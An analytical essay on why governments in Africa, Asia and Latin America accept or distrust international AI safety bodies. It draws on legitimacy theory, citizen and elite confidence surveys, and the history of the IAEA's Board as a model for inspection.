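# What makes international AI safety bodies legitimate to Global South governments

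## What it means for a government to accept an international body

Since 2023 governments have set up several international bodies that assess, test or write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have accepted some of these bodies more readily than others. Kenya has joined two very different ones. In November 2024 it helped found a network of government AI testing institutes and was the only African member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The network began as an American agency's project, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the UK government now coordinates it. In July 2026 Kenya also signed the agreement that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai,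 which China proposed and hosts. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including Russia and Iran. Most are developing countries, and Kenya is the only member that also belongs to the testing network.

Kenya's membership in these two bodies does not show what its officials think of them. They may regard both as fair. They may also have joined one for the training and the other for the contacts, or decided that staying out would be worse than joining.

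People disagree about whether such acceptance matters. Sumaya Nur Adan, a researcher on AI governance, set out both sides in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, shortly before Britain's AI summit of November 2023. In Adan's account, the case for a small club is that fewer parties agree faster, that most of the danger comes from the few countries with leading AI companies, and that rules made by a few can spread later, as the European Union's data protection law did. She counters that AI capabilities spread as they get cheaper, so everyone is exposed if a single country fails to stop the publication of software that helps to design biological weapons. She adds that exclusion breeds mistrust, and cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a treaty that rich countries negotiated among themselves in the 1990s and never concluded. That example is weaker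 than it looks, since France, one of the negotiating countries, walked out of the talks in 1998, but her argument about the spread of AI capabilities does not depend on it.

### Legitimacy as a belief

Legitimacy here means the belief, among those an institution addresses, that it exercises its authority appropriately. This definition follows Scholte (2019), in *Sources of Legitimacy in Global Governance*, and concerns what people think of an institution, not whether it deserves their approval. In Scholte's example, many of the people the World Bank affects might believe that it uses its power properly, while a philosopher could still find that it fails the standards of social justice. Conversely, an admirably designed body that nobody trusts has no legitimacy in this sense. Thomas (2013) distinguishes a third, legal meaning. A treaty can be valid in law without moral approval or belief in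 its legitimacy.

Belief that a rule ought to be obeyed is only one of three reasons for compliance that the political scientist Ian Hurd named. The others are fear of punishment and self-interest. A government might send an international body a yearly report on its largest data centres because a stronger state threatens to cut off its supply of chips, because it gets cheap computing power in return, or because its officials think the body has a right to the information. The report looks the same in each case, but the government's motive affects whether it keeps complying when circumstances change. Hurd argues in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* that a frightened state stops complying when nobody is watching, while a self-interested one keeps recalculating and leaves as soon as it finds something better. A state that believes in the rule complies out of habit and has to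 deliberate only if it considers breaking the rule.

Hurd argues that a government that has absorbed a rule counts following it among its interests, so legitimacy cannot be identified by looking for states that obey against their interests. Scholte offers a more usable test: whether people put up with particular decisions they dislike. A finance minister may object to the head of the International Monetary Fund and to the Fund's advice on spending, and still accept that the Fund is the right body to give such advice.

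"Kenya's view" of an international body is shorthand for the views of the ministers, diplomats and officials who decide the country's position, and they may disagree. A technology ministry that wants training may welcome a body that the foreign ministry distrusts. Hurd treats each state as a single actor with feelings about rules, but admits that this assumption is contentious.

### Four things an AI safety body might do

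How much a body needs governments to believe in its legitimacy depends on what it does. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, observed that a policy needs more justification when it overrides more important interests. He was explaining why Europeans had hardly worried for decades about the European Community's weak democratic credentials, because its policies rarely affected anything voters cared deeply about. The possible functions of an AI safety body can be roughly ranked in the same way, by the importance of the interests they would override.

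Scientific assessment demands the least of governments. A panel of experts reads the evidence and reports on what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. The report isn't binding, so a government that dislikes it can ignore it. Governments only have to accept that the experts are honest and competent, though they may also ask who chose the questions. Officials in Manila, for example, may find a report on engineered pandemics accurate but irrelevant to their concerns if it doesn't cover job losses in call centres.

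Testing means running experiments on AI models to measure their abilities and weaknesses. The testing network has so far worked on methods. Its first guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes, covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities. In a companion piece, Canada's institute urges evaluators to publish as much as they can but withhold sensitive details, such as those about chemical and biological weapons. This caution is sensible, but it means that a government without its own laboratory must take the most alarming results on trust.

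Standard setting goes further, because standards specify how developers should build or check a system, and developers who don't meet them may lose customers or access to markets. A small company in Nairobi might have to pay for an audit whose cost a company in California would hardly notice. Governments therefore care who drafts a standard, even when it is formally voluntary.

Accepting inspections requires the most from a government. Inspectors enter a country's facilities, look at equipment and records that the owners would prefer to keep private, and may report that the government has broken its commitments. A state that admits them gives up some control over its territory and its secrets. It has to believe that the inspectors are not working for a rival and would treat a powerful state the same way.

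This order is only approximate. A test effectively becomes a standard once a regulator refuses to license systems that fail it, and a government that accepted the test as science may then feel misled.

### Where the belief might come from

A government may accept an international body because it is represented there, meaning that it has seats, votes and actual influence in the body's decisions. Similarly, a tenant may accept a residents' association's ban on late-night noise because every floor has a vote and the tenant's own floor used it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. But a seat does not guarantee influence, just as a vote does not in a building where the owner of the top three floors always wins.

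Another tenant never goes to meetings but sees that the association fines the chairman's nephew like anybody else. This is procedural fairness, which means that the rules are known and are applied equally to the strong and the weak. Its opposite is selective enforcement, in which a common rule is enforced against some states but not others in the same position.

A government may accept an international body solely because of its performance, which includes whether it solves the problem it was set up to address and who gains from the solution. A government that gains little from the solution may still cooperate if it receives money, technology, training or products in return, an arrangement known as benefit-sharing. China's president, Xi Jinping, made an offer of this kind when he pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's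 *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

Scholars usually sort sources of legitimacy using Scharpf's distinction between input and output, which he developed for democracies. Input legitimacy rests on trust that decisions respond to what the governed want, and output legitimacy on trust that policies solve their common problems. Representation belongs on the input side, and performance and benefit-sharing on the output side. Procedural fairness fits neither well. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added a middle category, "throughput", for the quality of an institution's internal workings, meaning its accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. Scharpf doubted that strength on one side could fully make up for weakness on the other. But he was writing about citizens and their own governments, and only actual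 cases can settle whether the same holds for governments and international bodies.

Benefit-sharing is hard to distinguish from self-interest as a reason for accepting a body. A government may join only for the training places and leave if they are withdrawn. But officials may also come to see the body as legitimate if they take the benefits as a sign that it was made for countries like theirs. One test is whether the government still accepts the body when the benefits arrive late or run out.

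Scholte argues that legitimacy also depends on an institution's purpose, the character of its leaders, how trusting the person judging it generally is, and inequalities in the wider world. People who see world politics as a hierarchy of rich over poor may distrust a new body before it has done anything, and no voting rule will quickly remove that distrust.

Some would say this discussion takes the word "legitimacy" far too seriously, because governments use it to get what they want. One case that supports this view is the 2005 campaign by Brazil, Germany, India and Japan for permanent seats on the UN Security Council. *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion*, by Binder and Heupel, examines how the four justified their demand. "Rhetorical coercion" means arguing in public so that opponents cannot refuse without embarrassment. The tactic swayed neither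 the Council's permanent members nor the wider UN membership, and the four did not get their seats.

The episode shows that a complaint about legitimacy can serve a bid for status, and that even a well-aimed complaint may achieve nothing. It does not show that all such complaints are insincere, since shaming works only on people who hold the standard or fear the judgement of those who do. Hurd objects more broadly that self-interest should not be the default explanation merely because it can be made to fit any behaviour after the fact. Later conduct sometimes reveals a government's motive. If a government protests against an exclusive body until it is admitted, then helps to keep others out, its protest was a way of bargaining for admission.

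### Who the Global South is

The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. At the United Nations, most of them negotiate through the Group of 77 (G77), which now has 134 members and usually speaks together with China. India, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore all belong to the G77, but they differ in which international AI bodies they have joined. Kenya has joined both the testing network and the Shanghai organization, Singapore only the network, Brazil only the Shanghai organization, and India neither.

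Their circumstances explain some of this. India and Brazil are large enough to want a share in running international bodies, as their campaign for Security Council seats showed. Singapore is rich, depends on trade and has an AI safety institute that writes guidance for other evaluators, so it gains from tests that foreign regulators recognize. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* that the country was "moving from being merely a user to a creator of technology". Mozambique, which also signed in Shanghai, is on the UN's list of least developed countries. A government in that position is likely to put trained staff and affordable computing power well ahead of a say in how to test the newest American model.

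A G77 statement is a compromise that 134 governments could accept. It is good evidence of what they share, usually a demand for a say in decisions and for help with development, but poor evidence of what any one of them would give up in negotiations.

### How to tell what a government believes

Researchers cannot directly observe what a foreign ministry thinks, so they rely on officials' survey answers and public statements, and on what governments do.

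Surveys of elites, meaning people in leading positions in government, parties, business, media, research and civil society, come closest to measuring whether people believe an institution is legitimate. Researchers can ask respondents directly how much confidence they have in a named institution, and respondents have less reason to posture than a minister giving a speech. But a newspaper editor's trust in the World Health Organization is not government policy, and even a serving official answers as an individual.

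Diplomatic statements are official and go back decades. *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (Binder and Heupel, 2015) examines what states said about the Council in General Assembly debates between 1991 and 2009, and sorts praise and criticism by whether it concerned the Council's legal mandate, procedures or effectiveness. Such a record shows which arguments governments expect others to respect, but not whether the governments are sincere. Hurd expects leaders to shade their motives to look either like good international citizens or hard-headed. He also finds excuses informative, because a government that breaks a rule but insists it complied is acknowledging that the rule has some authority.

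Actions demand more of a government than statements do, but each kind of action is ambiguous. Joining can require little, and signing requires less than ratifying. China's legislature ratified the Shanghai agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of 38 founding members to approve it. At that point, Kenya and the other members had done little more than sign. Paying dues on time suggests commitment, though a poor state may fall behind because it lacks money. High compliance proves little by itself, because fear, interest and belief all produce it. Leaving is the most visible signal, but it may reflect one leader's quarrel, and staying may reflect inertia. Better evidence is whether governments defend an institution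 when someone powerful attacks it, especially if they have no money at stake and risk annoying the attacker.

Public opinion is an even less direct measure of whether a government accepts an international body. Citizens do not negotiate treaties, and many have never heard of the bodies in question. The research programme behind *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance* (Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin, 2022) ran parallel surveys of citizens and elites and found a consistent gap between their assessments of global institutions. A poll in Nairobi can help a Kenyan minister judge how much room there is to join an unpopular body or quit a popular one, but it does not show what the minister thinks of that body.

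## What surveys of citizens, elites and diplomats show

Researchers who study whether people see international organizations as legitimate have mostly questioned ordinary citizens, who are easier to reach than ministers. They can also recruit thousands of citizens for experiments, which can establish that a particular feature of an institution raises confidence in it. Ordinary surveys can't establish this, because people who already trust an institution tend to think well of everything about it.

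### An experiment with citizens

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran a survey experiment in late 2016 with about 5,700 people from the polling company YouGov's online panels in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Participants rated their confidence in international institutions from 0 (none at all) to 10 (complete). A control group only answered the question, while everyone else first read one sentence praising the institution. The researchers assigned the sentences at random, so any difference in average confidence between the groups had to come from the sentence or from chance.

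Participants went through three rounds, each about a different institution. One round covered the UN's handling of military conflicts, which is the job of the Security Council, where five of the fifteen members hold a veto. Another covered the UN's work under its climate change convention, where states decide by consensus. The remaining round covered the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and gives larger economies more votes.

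The six sentences of praise were adapted to each institution. In the round on military conflicts, one stated that "all countries have an equal say in United Nations (UN) decisions" on them. The others stated that the UN holds its meetings in public, responds on time, acts effectively, strengthens democracy in the countries affected, or benefits everyone equally. The table shows how much higher average confidence was than in the control group, in points on the 0 to 10 scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

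| What the sentence told participants | All three institutions | IMF | Security Council | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It strengthens democracy | 0.53* | 0.58* | 0.47* | 0.22 |
| It responds on time | 0.46* | 0.46* | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| It meets in public | 0.43* | 0.53* | 0.35* | 0.07 |
| It benefits everyone equally | 0.38* | 0.34* | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| It is effective | 0.37* | 0.38* | 0.23 | 0.16 |
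| All countries have an equal say | 0.26* | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

When Dellmuth and colleagues pooled the results for the three institutions, every sentence raised confidence. The largest effect, about half a point, was similar to the gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF in the control group. The "equal say" sentence had the smallest effect, which was not significant for any single institution. Based on the published figures, its true average effect could be anywhere from 0.05 points, which is next to nothing, to 0.46 points, which is about the same as the effect of meeting in public.

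This is weak evidence against the importance of representation, partly because the sentence saying that all countries have an equal say is false for two of the three institutions. Participants who knew about the veto had good reason not to believe it about the Security Council. In the climate round the sentence was roughly true, so it may have told people nothing new. It also means to an American that the United States has no special privileges, and to a South African that South Africa counts for as much as the United States. The averages combine responses to both meanings, and half the participants lived in Germany or the United States.

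In the IMF column, five of the six sentences raised confidence, compared with two for the Security Council and none for the climate convention. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people judge an institution by more standards when it can order states to do more. This fits Scharpf's observation that policies need more justification when they override more important interests. If so, people might accept an AI science panel for its purpose alone but would judge an AI inspectorate on its procedures, its results and who gains from it.

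However, the researchers offer other explanations that fit equally well. People know less about the IMF than about the UN, so a sentence about the IMF is more likely to change their minds. The Paris climate agreement was less than a year old during the experiment, and the publicity around it may have settled opinions. People may also see protecting the climate as so plainly good that they ask few further questions. The experiment covered only three institutions, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

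The measured effects are probably smaller than those of a lasting reputation, because participants read a single sentence once, and people react less to good news than to bad. The samples skew towards people with internet access, who at the time made up little more than 40% of Filipinos and 50% of South Africans. Participants in both countries answered in English.

### Confidence among elites

The best source on the views of people closer to government is a set of interviews with elites by Legitimacy in Global Governance, a research programme at the universities of Stockholm, Gothenburg and Lund. The programme conducted them between October 2017 and August 2019, mostly by telephone. *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, by Tallberg and Verhaegen, analyses the answers of 722 respondents in six countries. They said whether they had a great deal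 of confidence in an institution, quite a lot, not very much or none. The table gives the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot".

| Institution and how states share decisions | Brazil | Philippines | South Africa | Germany | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (equal votes) | 93 | 88 | 84 | 86 | 78 | 80 |
| Climate convention (equal status) | 77 | 69 | 59 | 60 | 55 | 63 |
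| World Trade Organization (equal status) | 73 | 48 | 39 | 57 | 46 | 59 |
| International Criminal Court (one vote per member) | 81 | 65 | 31 | 98 | 47 | 61 |
| World Bank (votes by economic weight) | 66 | 61 | 38 | 59 | 49 | 69 |
| IMF (votes by economic weight) | 63 | 44 | 37 | 56 | 45 | 63 |
| Security Council (five members with vetoes) | 59 | 52 | 33 | 55 | 73 | 55 |
| G20 (invited members only) | 60 | 43 | 30 | 39 | 68 | 57 |

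*Elite attitudes toward global governance*, by Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen, found that South African elites had the lowest average confidence in global institutions of any group in the survey. Yet 84% of them had confidence in the World Health Organization (WHO), compared with 33% for the Security Council. Among politicians and officials alone, the figures were 91% and 30%, respectively. A general distrust of international bodies cannot explain such a large difference between the two institutions.

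Tallberg and Verhaegen compared countries one institution at a time and found mixed support for the idea that elites have more confidence in institutions where their own country has a strong position. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, yet American elites had no more confidence in it than German elites, and slightly less than Brazilian elites. South Africa belongs to the G20, a group of large economies, and the Philippines does not, but Filipino elites had more confidence in it than South African elites (43% compared with 30%). The World Trade Organization gives all six countries the same formal status, but confidence in it ranged from 39% in South Africa to 73% in Brazil.

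Brazil and South Africa fit the theory especially poorly. Interviewers also asked respondents to rate their country's influence in the Security Council from 0 to 3. Brazilians gave an average of 0.5 and South Africans 0.9, although Brazil had been a non-permanent member ten times and South Africa three. Yet nearly twice as many Brazilians as South Africans had confidence in the Council.

The criminal court was the only institution for which a country's formal position matched its elites' confidence well. Their confidence may have shaped that position rather than resulted from it, since governments that distrust the court can stay out of it or leave. South Africa was still a member during the interviews, but its government had announced it would withdraw.

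The same percentages give more support to the idea that representation matters when institutions are compared within each country. Four of the institutions give some states a privileged position (the Security Council, the IMF, the World Bank and the G20), while three give all six countries equal status (the WHO, the climate convention and the World Trade Organization). Average confidence in the equal-status institutions was higher by 26 percentage points in South Africa, 19 in Brazil, 18 in the Philippines and 15 in Germany. The difference was only 6 points in the United States and 1 point in Russia, the only two of the six countries with a Security Council veto.

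Part of this gap comes from the WHO, which almost everyone liked. Without it, the gap falls to about 14 points in South Africa, 13 in Brazil, 8 in the Philippines and 6 in Germany. It disappears in the United States, and in Russia the privileged bodies score 8 points higher. The pattern remains in the first four countries, but it comes from a handful of institutions that differ in many other ways. The IMF imposes conditions on borrowers and the Security Council authorizes force, and either could make an institution less popular whatever its voting rules.

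Elites also do not automatically trust a body because their neighbours run it. Scholte and colleagues compared elites' average confidence in ten global institutions with their confidence in their country's main regional one, on a scale from 0 to 3. South African elites gave the African Union 1.1 and the global institutions 1.3. Brazilian elites gave Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, 1.4 and the global institutions 1.8. In the Philippines, the scores for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the global institutions were too close to tell apart. An AI organization made up mostly of developing countries would therefore still have to earn the confidence of their elites.

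### Fairness, effectiveness and influence

Country averages can hide what shapes individuals' confidence, so Tallberg and Verhaegen also analysed individual responses. They estimated how confidence in the IMF, the Security Council and the climate convention related to respondents' satisfaction with each institution's fairness, effectiveness and democracy, and to how much influence respondents thought their own country had in it. Each estimate holds the other ratings constant.

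The results are odds ratios. The odds of having confidence in the IMF are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. In the questionnaire in *LegGov Elite Survey* (Verhaegen, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2019), respondents rate the IMF's fairness from 1 to 10. The odds ratio for satisfaction with its fairness is 1.98, which means that the odds of having confidence nearly double with each additional point.

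If a Philippine official's other answers imply a 50% chance that she has confidence in the IMF, rating its fairness one point higher would raise her odds from 1 to 1.98 and the probability to 66%. A two-point increase would bring the probability to about 80%. The same odds ratio changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point, so a colleague who started at 20% would reach 33% with one extra point.

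Fairness predicted confidence in the IMF in each of the six countries, including Brazil, the Philippines and South Africa. When Tallberg and Verhaegen pooled the countries, it also predicted confidence in the climate convention (odds ratio 1.45) and the Security Council (1.25). Satisfaction with effectiveness was also a significant predictor for all three institutions, with odds ratios of 1.19 for the IMF, 1.25 for the climate convention and 1.92 for the Security Council. The 1.92 figure calls for caution because the separate estimates for the six countries ranged only from 1.02 to 1.41.

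Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021) repeated the exercise in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* with a larger group of 860, which included staff of global organizations. They predicted confidence in the IMF on a scale from 0 to 3 for a respondent with otherwise average answers. When that respondent moves from complete dissatisfaction with the IMF's fairness to complete satisfaction, predicted confidence rises from 0.80, a little below "not very much", to 2.45, about midway between "quite a lot" and "a great deal". The same change in satisfaction with the IMF's effectiveness raises predicted confidence only from 1.32 to 1.75.

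These are correlations, so the cause could run in either direction. For example, an official who has fallen out with the IMF over a loan may call it unfair because she already distrusts it. Interviewers also didn't define "fairness", so respondents may have had different problems of institutional design in mind, such as voting shares, the conditions attached to loans, or whether the IMF is as strict with rich countries as with poor ones.

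Elites ranked fairness last when interviewers asked them directly what they valued in an institution. Scholte and colleagues report that 43% put transparency first among the qualities of an institution's procedures, 31% expertise and 27% impartiality. On results, 63% gave priority to effective solutions, 21% to promoting democracy and 16% to a fair distribution of costs and benefits. Brazilian elites, however, ranked impartiality above expertise and a fair distribution above promoting democracy.

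People's stated priorities may be a poor guide to what drives their confidence. In 2021, Verhaegen and colleagues tested whether, for example, fairness ratings affected confidence more among respondents who said fairness was especially important to them, and found they did not. Ranking priorities also forces a choice that officials seldom face. Someone who ranks effective solutions first may still refuse to work with an institution she finds grossly unfair.

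### Does influence really not matter?

Respondents' views of how much influence their own country had did not significantly predict their confidence in any of the three institutions. Tallberg and Verhaegen conclude that reformers should make institutions more democratic, effective and fair, and meet demands for a greater voice only where that serves these ends. The evidence for this advice is less firm than it sounds. The advice would be convenient for an AI safety body, because writing even-handed rules is easier than redistributing votes.

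Respondents who saw their country as more influential were somewhat more likely to have confidence in each institution, with odds ratios of 1.25 for the IMF, 1.23 for the climate convention and 1.48 for the Security Council. None of these estimates is statistically significant, because the margins of error are large. For the Security Council, the published standard error implies a range from about 0.9 (a slight negative link) to 2.4 (a strong positive one), so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one that a diplomat would consider important.

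The margins are wide because people from the same country tend to think alike. Each calculation included more than 600 respondents, but they came from six countries, so they provide much less information than 600 unrelated people would. Tallberg and Verhaegen used a statistical method that allows for this, but no method can make up for having so few countries. Their separate results for each country and institution give eighteen estimates. Fourteen are above 1 and four are below, but none is statistically significant. All three South African estimates are above 1 (1.07, 1.47 and 1.24), and the Philippine ones range from 0.74 for the IMF to 1.83 for the climate convention.

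The odds ratios of 1.25 for influence and 1.98 for fairness are not directly comparable, though, because respondents rated influence on a four-point scale and fairness on a ten-point scale. One point is therefore a third of the influence scale but only a ninth of the fairness scale. Moving a third of the way up the fairness scale multiplies the odds of confidence in the IMF by almost 8, compared with 1.25 for influence. By this measure fairness was a much stronger predictor than influence, and better data would probably not change which was stronger.

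The 2021 article's calculation also includes how much respondents think their country benefits from the institution's decisions, which the earlier one left out. Perceived benefit predicted confidence in all three institutions. With benefit included, the estimates for influence drop almost to zero. On the 0 to 3 confidence scale, each step in influence goes with a change of 0.04 for the IMF, 0.01 for the Security Council and less than 0.01 for the climate convention. Each step in benefit goes with a rise of 0.07 for the IMF, 0.14 for the Security Council and 0.16 for the climate convention.

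Influence may only have appeared to matter because influential countries also tend to benefit. Or elites may want influence because it brings benefits. If Brazil uses its votes to get better terms, and Brazilian officials trust the institution more as a result, influence has raised their confidence through those benefits. A calculation that holds benefits constant removes that effect. The survey data can't show which explanation is right, because researchers questioned each person only once.

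Holding fairness constant creates a similar problem. An official who thinks the IMF is unfair because rich countries control the votes is objecting to how it distributes representation, but the calculation counts her objection under fairness. Tallberg and Verhaegen reply that answers on influence and fairness were only weakly related, so elites do not equate a greater say for their own state with fair governance. That is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that officials call an institution fair whenever it favours them.

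The survey evidence counts against the idea that each government simply wants more power for itself, but it shows little about whether governments want equal rules of representation. Interviewers asked how much influence the respondent's own country had, and never asked whether votes or seats were fairly shared. A Filipino diplomat could be content with her country's modest influence and still resent an institution that reserves a veto for five other countries.

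### Other countries' privileges

Tana Johnson's *Guilt by Association* (2011) examined rules that favour particular states, such as vetoes. According to Dellmuth and colleagues, Johnson found that organizations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states like the United States and Russia a special say. Privileging one country can thus harm an institution's reputation in others, even if their own position in it stays the same. As the title suggests, people's opinion of a powerful member may affect their opinion of the organization. A government that distrusts Washington might then distrust a testing network that began as an American agency's project, and one that distrusts Beijing might distrust an organization in Shanghai.

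The other study, by Binder and Heupel, examined more than 1,500 statements that states made about the Security Council in seven General Assembly debates. According to Dellmuth and colleagues' summary, states particularly criticized the Council's democratic limitations. Governments with an unfavourable view of the United States were also more likely to challenge the Council's legitimacy, which fits the idea of guilt by association.

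Governments willing to hand over some of their sovereignty to international organizations were also critical of the Council, which is more surprising, because one would expect the loudest critics to be states that want to be left alone. Some critics apparently objected to the existing Council but wanted one with more power to override governments. This is encouraging for AI safety bodies, because a government that complains about how an institution works may be open to a stronger one on better terms.

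Diplomats complain in public about who holds power in the UN Security Council, but a confidential survey finds no clear link between a country's influence and its elites' confidence. Tallberg and Verhaegen explain this contrast by arguing that governments use the language of legitimacy strategically, to win concessions, and do not really judge institutions by their own share of power. One example is the failed campaign by Brazil, Germany, India and Japan for permanent seats.

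But the contrast also has a more innocent explanation. The diplomats were discussing the Council's rules as a whole, whereas the survey asked about one country's influence under those rules. The diplomats also represented governments, while about half of the survey respondents were journalists, managers, academics and activists. In the Philippines, 65% of politicians and officials had confidence in the Security Council, compared with 38% of the other elites. When groups within one country differ that much, a figure for "elites" may be far from the view of the ministry that negotiates.

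### Why polls of citizens mislead about officials

The elite survey shared questions with the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of national populations, so the gap between elites and citizens can be measured. Across six global organizations and five countries, elites averaged 1.8 on the 0 to 3 confidence scale and citizens averaged 1.4. The gap was widest in Brazil, at 0.6. In the Philippines, citizens were slightly more confident than elites, mainly because they thought better of the economic organizations. The comparison did not include South Africa.

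Of all the elite groups, government officials differed most from the public in their views, with a gap of 0.6, while civil society leaders differed least, with a gap of 0.2. Polls of citizens are therefore least reliable as a guide to the views of government officials, who decide whether a country joins an international body.

Knowledge explains part of the difference. Verhaegen and colleagues report in the 2021 article that 62% of elite respondents in the five countries correctly answered three factual questions about the UN Security Council, the IMF and the human rights organization Amnesty International, compared with 20% of citizens. An official who has sat through IMF negotiations can judge how the institution treats her country, while many citizens know little more than its name and rely on a general feeling about foreign institutions. This is also a reason not to apply the results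 of the citizen experiment directly to governments, since a single sentence about voting rules is unlikely to change the mind of a diplomat who already knows them.

### Carrying the results over to AI

None of these surveys included questions about AI, and the last interviews took place four years before the first AI summit. The interviews also ended before Covid-19, so the WHO's high scores do not reflect its response to the pandemic. Applying the results to AI safety bodies means assuming that governments judge new institutions for a new technology much as they judged older ones for trade, war and climate.

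The number of relevant respondents is also small. The survey reached a total of 110 people from government bureaucracies in Brazil, the Philippines and South Africa, including judges and military officers as well as diplomats and civil servants. It had none from India, Kenya or Indonesia. The interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing names at random, because no complete list of a country's elites exists. Verhaegen and colleagues warn against extending the results to people outside the sample. The overall response rate was about 32%, ranging from 22% in Russia to 56% in the Philippines. People who agreed to a half-hour interview about international organizations may think better of them than those who declined.

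Confidence is also an imperfect measure of legitimacy. The researchers chose the word because it captures general faith in an institution without building fairness or effectiveness into the question. But a health official may be confident that the WHO employs good scientists and still deny that it has any right to inspect her laboratories. High confidence in an institution that mostly advises states is therefore weak evidence that states would accept orders from it. This is a serious gap in the evidence for an AI body that starts with scientific reports and hopes to move on to inspections.

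Many officials may not yet have an opinion about AI bodies. Scholte and colleagues report that only about half of elite respondents said they had heard of three less familiar organizations, including the one that coordinates internet domain names. The AI testing network and the Shanghai organization are younger and probably no better known outside the ministries that deal with them. If Dellmuth and colleagues are right that new information has more effect on people who know little about an institution, what officials hear in these bodies' first years could strongly influence their views. A story about a powerful country escaping the rules would then be especially harmful, since bad news changes opinions more than good news does.

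## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection in return for technical help

Unlike the institutions in these surveys, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects countries' facilities to check that governments are not diverting uranium and plutonium from civilian uses to weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that people who want an international agency for AI cite the IAEA more often than any other model. Most of the IAEA's 180 member states are developing countries, and few of these have left, though they have complained about its terms for seventy years.

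### What each side promises

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to make sure that nobody used the agency's help for military purposes. Its statute requires it to bear in mind "the special needs of the under-developed areas of the world".

Most of the IAEA's inspection work comes from a later agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under this treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any.

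A state that makes this promise signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material. The agency then keeps accounts of the material. Inspectors compare the state's records with what they weigh and measure, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. The agency can also start a special inspection when it has too little information to do its job, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. If material is missing, the agency's head reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find the state in breach of its agreement and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

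In return, states without nuclear weapons received promises that countries with nuclear technology would share it for peaceful uses and that the five nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Neither promise came with an amount or a deadline, whereas inspection has a timetable, and the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. It is therefore much easier to show that a developing country has broken its side of the bargain than that a nuclear power has.

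### Seats on the Board

Developing countries were arguing about the Board before the agency existed. In 1955 the United States and seven other governments drafted a statute that gave the Board sixteen seats. Ten were for countries that supplied technology or nuclear material, and the General Conference, where every member has one vote, would elect the other six. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to reconstruct what happened next.

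Twelve states, including India and Brazil, met in Washington in early 1956 to revise the draft. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India also proposed dividing the world into eight regions to allot seats. The group adopted this plan almost unchanged and enlarged the Board to 23 seats, ten of them elected. India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, also opposed strict safeguards.

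Africa gained less. At the conference that approved the statute in autumn 1956, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, but lost on a tied vote. Some governments believed there was an unwritten understanding that the region would get the second seat anyway, but it did not get it in the first election, in 1957. A separate seat, for the region's most technically advanced country, went to South Africa, then under apartheid.

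In 1961 the General Conference voted to add seats for the region, then again failed to elect an African country at the same meeting. India's delegate called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few of its members described as "second-class membership".

After further enlargements, the Board now has these seats:

| How a country gets its seat | Seats |
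|---|---|
| The outgoing Board designates it as one of the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in its region | 13 |
| Election from Latin America | 5 |
| Election from Africa | 4 |
| Election from Western Europe | 4 |
| Election from Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Election from the Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| Election from South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Election from the Far East | 1 |
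| Election to two seats that several African and Asian regions share | 2 |

Every Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Elected members held 10 of 23 seats in 1957 and hold 22 of 35 today, so the developing countries' campaign had an effect. But the outgoing Board still chooses the designated members, and Iran has complained since 2015 of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the nuclear-advanced states.

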